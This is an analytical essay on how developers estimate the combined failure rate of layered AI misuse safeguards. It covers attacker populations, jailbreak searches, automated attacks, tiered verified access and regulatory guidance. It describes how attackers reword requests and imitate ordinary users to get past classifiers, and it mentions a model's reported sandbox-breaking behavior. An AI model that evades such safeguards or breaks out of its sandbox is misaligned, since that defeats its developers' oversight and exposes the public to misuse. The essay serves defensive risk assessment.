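The effect of safeguards depends on how persistent people are. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, of which 80 last 30 days and 20 last 90 days. Without safeguards, 2% of the shorter attempts and 6% of the longer ones succeed, an average of 2.8 successes a year. If safeguards triple the time needed for the same progress, a 30-day attempt makes only as much progress as ten days' work would without them. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work, so all the shorter attempts fail. The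 longer attempts now get only as far as 30-day attempts did before, so 2% of them succeed. That leaves an average of 0.4 successes a year, all by the most persistent people.

The developer estimates the delay from a red-team test. Testers attack the refusal training and the classifiers together, so the measured times already include the effect of any overlap in what those layers miss. The developer therefore doesn't need a dependence assumption for them.

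Account bans are an exception. During the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results. Adding the times is reasonable if getting around a ban takes about as long regardless of how someone got past the other layers, but it would be wrong if the methods that defeat the classifiers also tend to avoid bans or trigger them.

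The model covers only novices who make such long attempts, so it leaves out incidental requests, most casual misusers and skilled attackers. The hypothetical developer relies on expert judgment that the AI system could not raise the risk above the threshold in any other way. Clymer and colleagues note that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests could cause serious harm. In that case, an attacker may need only one short lapse in the safeguards.

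The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent. This assumption fails when a working jailbreak becomes public and helps everyone at once, so the paper also simulates a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With its example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, which would leave enough time for the developer's planned one-month response. The paper describes the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so the three-month result is an illustration and should not be read as a forecast.

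### Models that separate attackers by capability

Other risk models divide attackers by skill and resources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. It does this separately for different combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.

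Their method can represent an attacker's skill as a shared cause that affects several steps of an attack. The stratified estimate likewise treats the threat population as a shared cause that changes every layer's miss rate. If the model leaves out the shared cause, steps that are independent for any given attacker appear correlated. Layers can appear correlated for the same reason when a developer pools the populations.

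Easier attacks may attract more attackers, but the method does not measure this effect, and the same gap affects the stratified formula. Suppose that in half of all months 100 determined requests arrive and 10% get through, and in the other half 300 arrive and 30% get through. Misses average 50 a month, but multiplying the average number of requests by the average of the two miss rates gives only 40. The developer can avoid this error by dividing total misses by total requests instead of averaging the monthly rates.

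*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, with attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. The figures are tentative because AI systems playing the role of experts estimated the effect of AI in eight of the models, and human experts did so in only one.

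These nine models leave out safeguards. They assume every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers could get past most safeguards at the time. The researchers suggest a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gains this access.

Using one value of that probability for everyone would lose much of the benefit of separating attackers. Suppose that with full access hobbyists would cause $90 million of damage and state agencies $10 million, and that 10% of hobbyists and 90% of agencies get past the safeguards. The expected damage is $18 million, but applying the average access rate of 50% to both groups gives $50 million. Each of the nine models already specifies a level of attacker, so the researchers could give each one its own access probability and produce a stratified estimate.

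The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. The quantities in the stratified formula are probably also harder to estimate than its probabilities. In the million-request example, the joint miss rate for determined requests must be between 10% and 50%, so the choice of dependence assumption can change the estimated harm from that group by at most a factor of five. An estimate of the harm per miss could easily be wrong by more than that.

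The average harm per miss can also hide rare disasters, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues recommend modeling separately. An average of 10,000 units could mean that every miss involving a determined attacker causes 10,000 units of harm, or that one in 10,000 causes 100 million and the rest cause none. With 500 misses a month, the expected harm is 5 million units in both cases. In the second case, about 95% of months would have no harm from attackers, and most of the others would have 100 million units. A developer deciding whether a risk is tolerable needs to know the chance of a 100-million-unit month as well as the average.

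### How finely to divide attackers

Treating determined attackers as a single population groups hobbyists with a free weekend together with government laboratories. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose a profile before running a test, so readers could tell which attackers the result applies to.

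An attacker's time, money and knowledge of the field affect different parts of the stratified formula. Time and money limit how many tries an attacker can make, so they mainly affect the chance that at least one try gets through. Knowledge of the field can increase the harm from a miss, because an expert may need only one missing detail to carry out a plan. A developer who ranked attackers on a single scale from weak to strong would mix up these effects.

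Current safety policies rarely provide enough detail for such an estimate. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' policies and found that several did not describe attackers at all. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The company Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. A red team could use that description to set a budget.

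The RAND Corporation divides cyber operations into five levels of capability, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues use in their nine models. The second level, for example, describes one person with good security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000. A developer could use these levels to divide the determined population into smaller groups. But like the other taxonomies that Zhang reviews, they cover only people who intend harm, so the developer would have to add incidental requests separately.

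Splitting a population into more groups never loosens the worst-case limit if the miss rates are exact, but each new group needs its own test data. At 300 cases per group, five levels of attacker would require 1,500 cases. Murray, Barrett and colleagues started from 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type, which would require 168,000 cases, but kept only the most plausible and important ones. A developer could similarly split a population only where the groups differ enough in miss rates or harm to change a decision.

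## When the mix is uncertain or attackers pose as ordinary users

A stratified estimate requires knowing roughly how many harmful requests come from each population. The main objection to separate assumptions is that developers rarely know this. They see the request but not how the sender arrived at it, and attackers can word their requests as ordinary users would. The mix can also change whenever the developer changes the safeguards, because attackers look for the easiest way through.

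### How few attackers it takes

Suppose two layers each miss a share p of harmful requests, and a share ε of those requests comes from determined attackers. If the layers fail independently on ordinary requests and always fail together on attackers' requests, then

joint = (1 − ε)·p² + ε·p

The two terms are equal when ε = p/(1 + p). If p is 5%, attackers therefore account for half of the joint misses once they send 4.8% of the harmful requests. If each of their misses does H times as much harm as an ordinary one, they account for half of the harm when

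ε = p / (H + p)

With H at 1,000, that is about one request in 20,000.

| Attackers' share of harmful requests | Joint miss rate | Attackers' share of joint misses | Attackers' share of harm, if H is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% | 2% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.30% | 17% | 99.5% |
| 4.8% | 0.48% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 83% | over 99.9% |

The joint miss rate is almost the same in the first two rows, although total harm is about ten times higher in the second.

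The break-even share also depends on how the layers perform on each group. If attackers' searching raises both layers' miss rates on their requests from 5% to 50%, the break-even share falls to 1 in 200,000. If the layers' misses on ordinary requests are correlated at 0.3 instead of zero, ordinary requests do more harm and the break-even share rises to about 1 in 3,000.

The formula can be written as p² + ε·p(1 − p), which is the φ identity with ε in place of φ. A mix with 10% attackers therefore has the same joint miss rate, 0.73%, as a mix with no attackers and a correlation of 0.1. If missing an attacker does 1,000 times the harm of missing an ordinary user, the first mix is almost 700 times as harmful as the second. A developer cannot distinguish the two mixes from the overall joint miss rate alone.

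Measuring ε directly would take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that attackers send fewer than 1 in 20,000 of harmful requests, reviewers would have to examine about 60,000 harmful requests and find none from an attacker. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, they would need about 600 million exchanges to find that many. They would also have to recognize every attacker's request they saw.

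### Attackers who imitate ordinary users

A developer could try to sort requests by how suspicious they look and apply the milder assumption to those that seem ordinary. Suppose a sorting system recognizes 90% of the 1,000 attacker requests in the million-request example. The other 100 end up in the ordinary group, where up to 50 of them could get past both layers and cause 500,000 units of harm. That is about 90 times the harm from all the incidental and casual requests if the layers fail independently on them.

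The developer's estimate would not show this. Using the miss rates for incidental requests and assuming independence, the developer would expect those 100 requests to cause about 5,000 units of harm, which is 100 times too low. Most of the error comes from the miss rates, because assuming independence with the attackers' true miss rates would give 300,000 units.

If the developer then relaxes the checks on ordinary-looking requests, attackers have more reason to imitate them. If 900 of the 1,000 attacker requests look ordinary instead of 100, the possible harm from the ordinary-looking group rises to 4.5 million units.

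*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models attackers' imitation of ordinary users as a game between a defender who classifies behavior and an attacker who wants to do damage without standing out. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the attacker copies the distribution of normal behavior, but only among the most rewarding types of attack.

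For example, suppose 60% of ordinary users' requests are of type A, 30% of type B and 10% of type C, and only B and C are worth an attacker's effort. The attacker then sends three requests of type B for every one of type C, as ordinary users do. The ratio of attack requests to ordinary requests is the same for both types, so judging by type alone, a type B request is no more suspicious than a type C request.

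But attackers have no reason to send type A requests, no matter how easily they get through. In the analysis, the defender should therefore weigh features by how much they are worth to an attacker. For safeguards, this suggests choosing the dependence assumption based on what someone could do with the answer, not how innocent the request looks. A developer could apply a milder assumption to requests for offensive jokes and keep the worst-case assumption for any request whose answer would help someone build a weapon, including the historian's letter if translating it would reveal something useful.

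The defender's equilibrium strategy also limits the damage from attackers who don't behave as the model predicts, such as someone running a badly tuned script, because it minimizes the largest loss any attacker behavior can cause. A defender who knows that some attackers are predictable may do better by catching those first and using the equilibrium strategy on the rest.

### The debate about terrorism

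Terrorism researchers have argued for years about whether to plan for chance or for an opponent who reacts. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the two for a defender with a limited budget to protect several sites. The best plan against chance concentrates the money on the sites where it reduces expected damage the most, while the best plan against a strategic opponent spreads the money to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site. Neither plan matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

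Brown and Cox object to estimating attack probabilities in the usual way because attackers may react to the estimates. If attackers learn how the defender ranks possible attacks and avoid the top-ranked ones, the ranking becomes wrong. If they are unsure what will work and choose whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will correctly predict their choice.

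A patient attacker who waits until success is nearly certain attacks rarely but usually succeeds. One request in a month adds almost nothing to ε, so a low share of attacker requests is weak evidence that attackers do little harm.

Brown and Cox also show how pooled records can mislead a defender who doesn't know which attackers are skilled. In their invented data, type A attacks look four times as successful as type B, but type B works better for both groups:

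| | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

Type B looks weak only because ordinary attackers made nearly all of those attempts. Strengthening defenses against type A may push attackers toward type B, which would roughly double each group's success rate. Similarly, a jailbreak may look harmless in a developer's logs because thousands of unskilled people have tried it and failed.

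### Planning for an attacker who may or may not be strategic

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, combined the two approaches. In their model, a government divides a budget among cities. With probability q the attacker is strategic, meaning that the attacker sees the defenses and chooses the best target. Otherwise the attacker chooses cities with fixed probabilities, whatever the government does. The expected loss is

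L = q · Σ hi · pi(ci) · xi + (1 − q) · Σ h′i · pi(ci) · xi

Here xi is the value of city i, ci is the money spent on defending it, and pi(ci) is the chance that an attack succeeds despite that spending. The strategic attacker chooses city i with probability hi and the non-strategic one with probability h′i. Because a strategic attacker always goes where the expected damage is greatest, and if one attack is certain to occur, the formula becomes

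L = q · max(pi(ci) · xi) + (1 − q) · Σ h′i · pi(ci) · xi

Shan and Zhuang used the 2004 security budget of $675 million for 47 American urban areas, with estimated property losses as the cities' values. In one of their cases, a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to choose New York or Chicago, and about $69 million of spending halves the chance that an attack on a city succeeds. Their results give these expected losses, in millions of dollars:

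| Plan | Cities defended | Loss if strategic | Loss if non-strategic | Loss if equally likely to be either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a non-strategic attacker | 2 | 57.0 | 7.5 | 32.3 |
| Assume a strategic attacker | 6 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Assume either is equally likely | 5 | 24.5 | 16.4 | 20.5 |

If the government defends only New York and Chicago, a strategic attacker will attack San Francisco instead. Wrongly assuming a non-strategic attacker therefore adds $36.1 million to the loss, compared with $13.4 million for wrongly assuming a strategic one. When the two types of attacker are equally likely, the best plan is only about 2% better than planning for a strategic attacker.

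The first two plans do equally well when 57.0q + 7.5(1 − q) = 20.9, which corresponds to a 73% chance that the attacker is non-strategic. Shan and Zhuang prove that such a threshold always exists. Planning for a strategic attacker does at least as well as planning for a non-strategic one when the chance of a non-strategic attacker is at or below the threshold.

The 73% threshold is the lowest in Shan and Zhuang's 12 main cases. In three of the others, the threshold is 100% only because both plans lead to the same loss. When they varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, the threshold stayed above 58%, but they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases.

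The result also depends on the model's assumptions that the government knows q and how often a non-strategic attacker would choose each city. Strategic attackers in the model see every defense and value the cities as the government does. Each extra dollar spent on a city has less effect than the last, and the government cannot deter attacks or hide its defenses. An AI developer usually knows neither q nor exactly what attackers have learned about the safeguards.

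### From dividing a budget to crediting safeguards

Shan and Zhuang compare losses from different ways of spending the same money. A dependence assumption, by contrast, changes the developer's estimate, and it changes harm only if the developer acts on that estimate. To test whether their result applies to dependence assumptions, we need an example in which the assumption leads to a decision.

Suppose a developer has one layer that misses 5% of harmful requests and can afford one improvement. The developer can reduce that layer's miss rate to 4% or add a second layer that also misses 5%. Under worst-case dependence, the second layer adds nothing, so a developer who assumes the worst case for everyone will improve the first layer. If the layers in fact fail independently on ordinary requests and always together on attackers' requests, and attackers' misses do 1,000 times the harm, a million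 harmful requests cause this much harm:

| Attackers' share of harmful requests | Harm after improving the first layer | Harm after adding a second layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 42,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | 52,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 440,000 | 502,500 |

Improving the first layer is the better choice only if attackers send more than about 1 in 270 harmful requests. In Shan and Zhuang's terms, planning for attackers is better until ordinary requests exceed 99.6% of the total. That threshold is much higher than their 73%, but ordinary requests may well exceed it too.

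The more harmful mistake is also reversed. Adding the second layer causes at most 25% more harm than improving the first, because the miss rate for attackers is 5% with the second layer and 4% with the improved first layer. Improving the first layer can cause up to 16 times as much harm as adding the second. This result depends on how much the first layer improves. If the developer could reduce its miss rate to 1%, improving it would be better once attackers sent more than about 1 in 5,300 harmful requests.

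The harm ratio matters just as much. If missed requests from attackers did no more harm than missed requests from ordinary users, improving the first layer to 4% would be better only if attackers sent more than 79% of the requests. Shan and Zhuang don't need a harm ratio because, in their model, a successful attack on a city does the same damage whoever carries it out.

The loss formula also has no term for harm to bystanders. Moving money from Chicago to San Francisco doesn't inconvenience anyone in San Francisco, but a stricter classifier blocks more harmless requests. The developer would have to include the harm from those blocks before deciding that planning for attackers leads to a lower loss.

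Developers can use Shan and Zhuang's method to compare the losses from two mistaken beliefs, but their threshold does not show that a worst-case assumption is best for safeguards.

### Ranges for the mix

A developer can use a range for ε instead of guessing a single value. Iskandar does something similar by replacing each uncertain input's probability distribution with a pair of limits that the true distribution must lie between.

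In the two-layer formula, expected harm rises linearly with ε, so the developer only has to calculate it at the two ends of the range. If attackers send between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of the harmful requests, a million requests cause between 3,000 and 52,500 units of harm. Adding the second layer is better than improving the first to 4% throughout this range, so the developer can choose between them without a better estimate of ε.

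Brown and Cox likewise point out that information has no value if it cannot change the decision. A developer should therefore spend effort measuring the mix only when the range includes a value at which the choice would change.

A minimum attacker share is a simpler precaution. The developer decides in advance never to assume fewer than, say, 1 attacker request in 10,000, even if none appear in the logs. At that minimum, attackers would cause 5,000 units of harm per million requests in the two-layer example, twice as much as everyone else. The minimum is then the most important number in the estimate, and the developer should explain how they chose it.

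Stating the minimum as a number of requests per month is safer than stating it as a share. Suppose attackers send 50 of a million harmful requests. If ordinary requests double, the attackers' share, ε, falls by about half, but their 50 requests still cause the same 2,500 units of harm. If the minimum were a share, a growing service could appear safer per request merely because it attracted more ordinary users.

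### The worst case over a set of mixes

Brown and Cox advise minimizing the largest expected loss, a method called robust optimization. This method requires a set of plausible probabilities. In their example with plans A and B, the chance that attackers choose A is zero, 30% or 40%, depending on what the attackers can find out beforehand.

For safeguards, the set would contain different mixes of users, and the result depends heavily on which mixes the developer includes. In the two-layer example, if attackers send at most 1 in 1,000 of the harmful requests in any mix, the robust choice is to add the second layer. If the set includes mixes where they send up to 1 in 100, the robust choice is to improve the first layer, even though this would cause over eight times as much harm as adding the second if the true share were 1 in 20,000. A set of every possible mix would include one with only attackers,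 which brings back the single worst-case assumption.

The developer therefore needs a reason for the upper limit, and an audit can supply one. If reviewers can recognize attackers' requests and find none among 3,000 harmful requests, that supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The result holds only until attackers respond to the next change in the safeguards.

### Identity checks and tiered access

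A developer can also make the populations easier to tell apart by asking users who they are. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos.

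Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that users are separated in this way because the skills that help a security team find and fix a weakness also help a criminal exploit it. The content of a request often can't show which of the two sent it, so Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research and tasks such as penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead, so ordinary users who are treated as possible attackers lose less.

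In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. Like any refusal rate, that figure does not show how many users are attackers.

The verified users are easier to count. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access:

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
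| Defense | Investigating incidents and analyzing malware | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations also provide their registration details. Applicants for Red Team access must provide evidence of their security work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

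These checks make the weights in a stratified estimate partly observable, because Anthropic knows how many people have each level of access and can usually review what they do. It could estimate the harm from each level separately, using miss rates specific to that level. But Mythos is also available to some people besides verified applicants, since Pogorelec reports that Enterprise customers can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses.

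### How separate access changes the mix

Moving verified professionals to a separate service raises the share of attackers among the remaining users. Suppose a general service receives 10,000 potentially dangerous cybersecurity requests, 9,900 from professionals and 100 from attackers. If 90% of the professionals' requests move to the verified service, the attackers' share of the rest rises from 1% to about 9%. The number of attacker requests hasn't changed, but the developer now has a stronger reason to use the worst-case assumption on the general service, and strict blocking there affects far fewer professionals.

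A few attackers who pass verification can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose the general service lets through 5% of attackers' requests and the verified service lets through all of them. If 5 of every 100 attacker requests come through the verified service, they produce 5 harmful answers, about as many as the other 95. This example exaggerates the risk from Anthropic's program, which keeps some safeguards at every level and prohibits activities such as extortion and mass destruction of data.

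Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, studied the same problem at airports. A trusted traveler passes a background check and then goes through lighter screening, which frees staff to screen everyone else more thoroughly. In their model, the chance of detecting an attacker is

P = 1 − e^(−γt)

where t is the amount of screening and γ is a constant. Each additional minute of screening therefore helps less than the one before.

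Suppose screening catches 60% of attackers, half of all travelers become trusted, and the airport halves their screening. Detection falls to about 37% in the trusted line and rises to about 75% in the other. The program catches more attackers overall than equal screening would if fewer than about 39% of them get into the trusted line. Jackson and colleagues conclude that attackers who exploit the program reduce its benefits but do not always eliminate them.

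The 39% does not apply to AI services, because relaxing a classifier for verified users does not free staff to check everyone else. Instead, it lets the developer block more on the general service without stopping professionals' work. The number of attackers the developer can tolerate among verified users depends on how much the safeguards differ between the two services and how much more harm an attacker could do with the less restricted one.

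Jackson and colleagues consider three ways into the trusted line: an attacker applies and passes the check, an attacker tricks or coerces a trusted traveler, or a trusted traveler later becomes an attacker. Anthropic's requirements address similar risks. Identity and business checks make false applications harder, while multi-factor authentication and short-lived access keys make it harder to misuse someone else's account. Organizations that want Red Team or Specialized access must also confirm that they run background checks on staff, although these checks cannot rule out that someone will become an attacker later.

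Verification establishes who a user is but not how they arrived at a request. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work by verified users, and a tester who rewords a blocked request twenty times is searching for wording that gets through, much as an attacker would. The developer should therefore not assume independence just because the user is verified. Verification can, however, justify a lower estimate of the harm from each miss.

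Checks on ordinary accounts are much narrower. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to ask for identification from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal. Such a check can help legitimate users mistaken for attackers, but it does nothing about attackers whose requests look too ordinary for the safeguards to flag their accounts. The developer therefore still needs a range or a minimum for those attackers' share of requests to the general service.

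## Whether one worst-case default overstates the risk

A developer who cannot tell attackers from ordinary users could assume worst-case dependence for everyone. Dividing the worst-case joint miss rate by the measured one shows how much this overstates the risk. A ratio of 1 means the worst case is accurate, and a ratio of 8 means the stack lets through only an eighth of what the developer assumes.

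### Size of the overstatement

Yang measured joint misses without an attacker, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured them while an automated search adapted to the safeguards. Their results give these ratios:

| Layers | Measured joint miss rate | Worst case | Worst case ÷ measured | Independence | Measured ÷ independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge, no attacker | 1.3% | 10.5% | 8 | 1.4% | 0.9 |
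| Two AI judges, no attacker | 5.2% | 10.5% | 2 | 1.1% | 4.7 |
| Four pairs of safeguards, under attack | 66% to 76% | 65% to 73% | 1 | 48% to 55% | 1.4 |
| Six safeguards, under attack | 57% | 65% | 1.1 | 14% | 4 |
| All seven safeguards, under attack | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 0.4% | 5.5 |

Assuming independence is accurate only for the rules and the judge. In the other four rows, the worst case is closer to the measured rate. The last row is the least certain because it is based on very few successful attacks.

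The ratio of 8 is also uncertain because it depends on seven joint misses among 560 dangerous actions. The 95% confidence interval for that joint miss rate is 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true ratio could be from 4 to 21. Across all of Yang's pairs, and under both ways of counting escalations to a human, the ratio ranges from 4.0 to 8.7 when rules are paired with a judge and from 1.2 to 2.0 when two judges are paired.

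### Why the ratio varies

For two layers, the overstatement has a simple meaning:

worst case ÷ joint = 1 ÷ (share of the better layer's misses that the other layer also misses)

The worst case assumes that the weaker layer misses everything the stronger layer misses. If the layers are actually independent, this overstates the joint miss rate by a factor of one divided by the weaker layer's miss rate. Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, so the worst case would be about 7.5 times the true rate under independence. On the collection that included cloud systems, the rules missed 52.9%, which lowers the factor to 1.9. On the risky code snippets from another research team, the rules missed 431 of 558 and their misses overlapped with the judges', so the factor was below 1.3. The overstatement is therefore large only when the weaker layer has a low miss rate and its misses overlap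 little with the other layer's.

The ratio can grow quickly in larger stacks. If escalations count as misses, the best of Yang's four judges missed 55 dangerous actions and all four missed the same 19, so the worst-case estimate was 2.9 times the actual number. Adding the rules cut the joint misses to 2 and raised the ratio to about 28. If escalations count as caught, the best judge missed only 8 actions, so the ratios are 1.6 without the rules and 4 with them.

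### The case for a single default

A single default does not require the developer to know how many requests come from attackers. This advantage is real only if the layers' miss rates hold for every population, since a worst-case limit calculated from ordinary requests says nothing about attackers. A developer who has measured each layer on each population can still avoid guessing the mix. If p(l, k) is layer l's miss rate on population k, then for any mix

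joint ≤ max over k of [min over l of p(l, k)] ≤ min over l of [max over k of p(l, k)]

The expression on the right rates each layer by its worst population and then picks the best layer. The middle expression picks the best layer for each population and then takes the worst population, and it can be much lower. Neither uses the populations' weights.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% under the genetic search and 19% under the model-run attack, while their refusal prompt let through 75% and 7%. Rating each safeguard by its worst attack gives a limit of 19% on what gets past both. Using the better safeguard's rate for each attack lowers the limit to 7%, though this figure is approximate and doesn't cover an attacker who tries both methods on the same goal. A developer can therefore be cautious about the mix of attacks and still account for which safeguard works better against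 each one.

Supporters of the default can also point out that nobody has established independence, even for the pairs that showed no correlation. Yang's rules and judges all failed the test for independence. But a developer can give the second layer some credit without proving independence. With seven joint misses in 560 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate on such actions is below 2.3%, however the layers are related. That limit is less than a quarter of the 10.5% worst case.

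The argument from severity is harder to answer, because understating the chance of a catastrophe does more harm than overstating it. Eslamimehr argues that convenience for many users cannot justify even a rare response that makes terrorism or biological misuse much easier. The SAGE design therefore sets a ceiling on catastrophic risk first, and considers refusals of harmless requests only when choosing among the options below that ceiling. Shan and Zhuang also favored planning for a strategic attacker in their work on security budgets, although their result does not apply directly to safeguards.

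Unequal costs justify a high estimate, but not necessarily the highest possible one. Suppose each percentage point of understated risk costs u and each point of overstated risk costs o. The estimate with the lowest expected cost is then the value that the true rate stays below with probability

u / (u + o)

If understating the risk is 19 times as bad as overstating it, the developer should choose a value with a 95% chance of being high enough. For the rules and the judge, that value is roughly the 2.3% limit. The developer would choose the top of the possible range only if understating the risk were infinitely worse.

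A supporter of the default could reply that the 2.3% allows for sampling error but not for the chance that real requests differ from the test. SAGE applies Eslamimehr's formula for this kind of doubt to the risk of a single response. The formula gives a weight of 1 − ε to the calibrated estimate and ε to the worst possible outcome, where ε is the amount of change in conditions that the developer wants to allow for. For the rules and the judge, an ε of 10% gives an estimate of 2.2%, which rises to 5% only when ε is about 40%. A developer who uses the full 10.5% is in effect giving the test no weight.

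### The case against it

A single worst-case default gives a layer credit only if it is better than every other layer, which can lead a developer to choose the wrong layer. In Yang's count, which treats escalations as misses, three judges from the same vendor together missed 32 dangerous actions. Adding the rules cut this to 4, while adding a fourth judge cut it only to 19.

The worst-case default wrongly ranks the fourth judge above the rules. The best of the three judges missed 10.9% on its own. The rules missed 13.9%, so adding them would not change the estimate, but adding the fourth judge, which missed 9.8%, would lower it slightly. The product rule gives the same wrong ranking because it also uses only the layers' separate miss rates.

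A developer using the default can still add the rules as an extra margin of safety. But every layer costs money and may block legitimate requests, so a layer that never improves the official estimate is hard to justify when budgets are tight.

A single worst-case total can also hide where the harm comes from. In the earlier million-request example, incidental requests account for 95% of the worst-case misses but less than 1% of the harm. A developer can easily fix this by applying the same default to every population and reporting each result separately. The objection therefore applies to publishing one total and has little to do with the dependence assumption.

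The effect on ordinary users is more serious. Suppose a company's policy allows a joint miss rate of 2%. Its best layer misses 4%, and adding a second layer of a different kind lowers the joint miss rate to 0.5%. The stack already meets the target, but under the worst-case default the company has to halve the best layer's miss rate, most likely by making it block more.

A stricter default would most affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about sensitive subjects. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of their middle-layer probe so that it blocked only 1% of 805 general instructions. On harmless prompts about the same topics as harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 8% for the model alone to 26% with the probe. A developer who tests a stricter setting only on general traffic would miss most of these added refusals.

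Stricter settings may also add little protection against blunt requests. Eslamimehr sent 84 test cases to each of ten commercial models and found low rates of harmful compliance. The models differed mainly in how useful they were on harmless requests and how well they redirected harmful ones. But the study relied on AI judges, and it sent each case only once, so it shows little about people who keep trying.

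Crediting extra layers can also hurt ordinary users, because a developer who receives credit for each new layer may add too many. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts. The developer also has to measure refusals of harmless prompts on the assembled stack, whatever rule is used to combine misses.

### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance leaves most of this choice to developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a summary of the institute's longer paper, sets out five steps:

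- state what the safeguards must achieve, preferably including the threat actors and assumptions
- describe the planned safeguards
- gather evidence that they are sufficient
- plan regular reassessments
- decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough

As evidence, the institute accepts red-teaming of "either all safeguards combined or individual components", tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. It recommends that outside parties gather or assess some of it. The request to name threat actors fits well with separate assumptions for each population. But the summary gives no rule for combining miss rates, so a developer could test every component separately, multiply the results and still appear to have followed all five steps.

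The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, mostly avoids the problem by having a red team attack the refusal training and classifiers together. It also requires the developer to show that the test understates how well the safeguards work. Red-team members should be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and should have competitive resources and good incentives. The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. Even a developer who prefers joint tests may therefore need a rule for combining some of the layers.

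The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for companies with general-purpose AI models, applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to defining their own criteria for acceptable risk and using them when deciding whether to release a model. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

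The chapter's recitals, which set out its principles, support both sides. One recognizes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data, which favors a worst-case default. Others call for measures proportionate to the risk and for targeted methods, such as reducing biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities. The recitals also say that more efficient alternatives deserve recognition if a company can demonstrate that they are at least as safe. A measured joint miss rate could be part of that demonstration, but the recitals do not say how to calculate one from separate layers.

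Google DeepMind also favors safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the goal as showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. It notes that someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, may be able to get around many of the safeguards at once. A worst-case dependence assumption does not cover this, because it sets the combined miss rate equal to the best layer's miss rate, which is valid only if that layer is still running. The developer has to add the risk of stolen weights separately.

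Engineers in older safety fields put more effort into creating independence. Brewer's *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* describes how designers of American nuclear weapons use incompatibility, isolation and inoperability to build safety subsystems that work independently and predictably in a wide range of environments. IAPS (2024), a think tank, applied a similar idea to AI when it asked NIST, the US standards agency, to recommend several measures "with independent failure mechanisms". Both treat independence as a design goal, but a developer still has to check whether the design achieved it.

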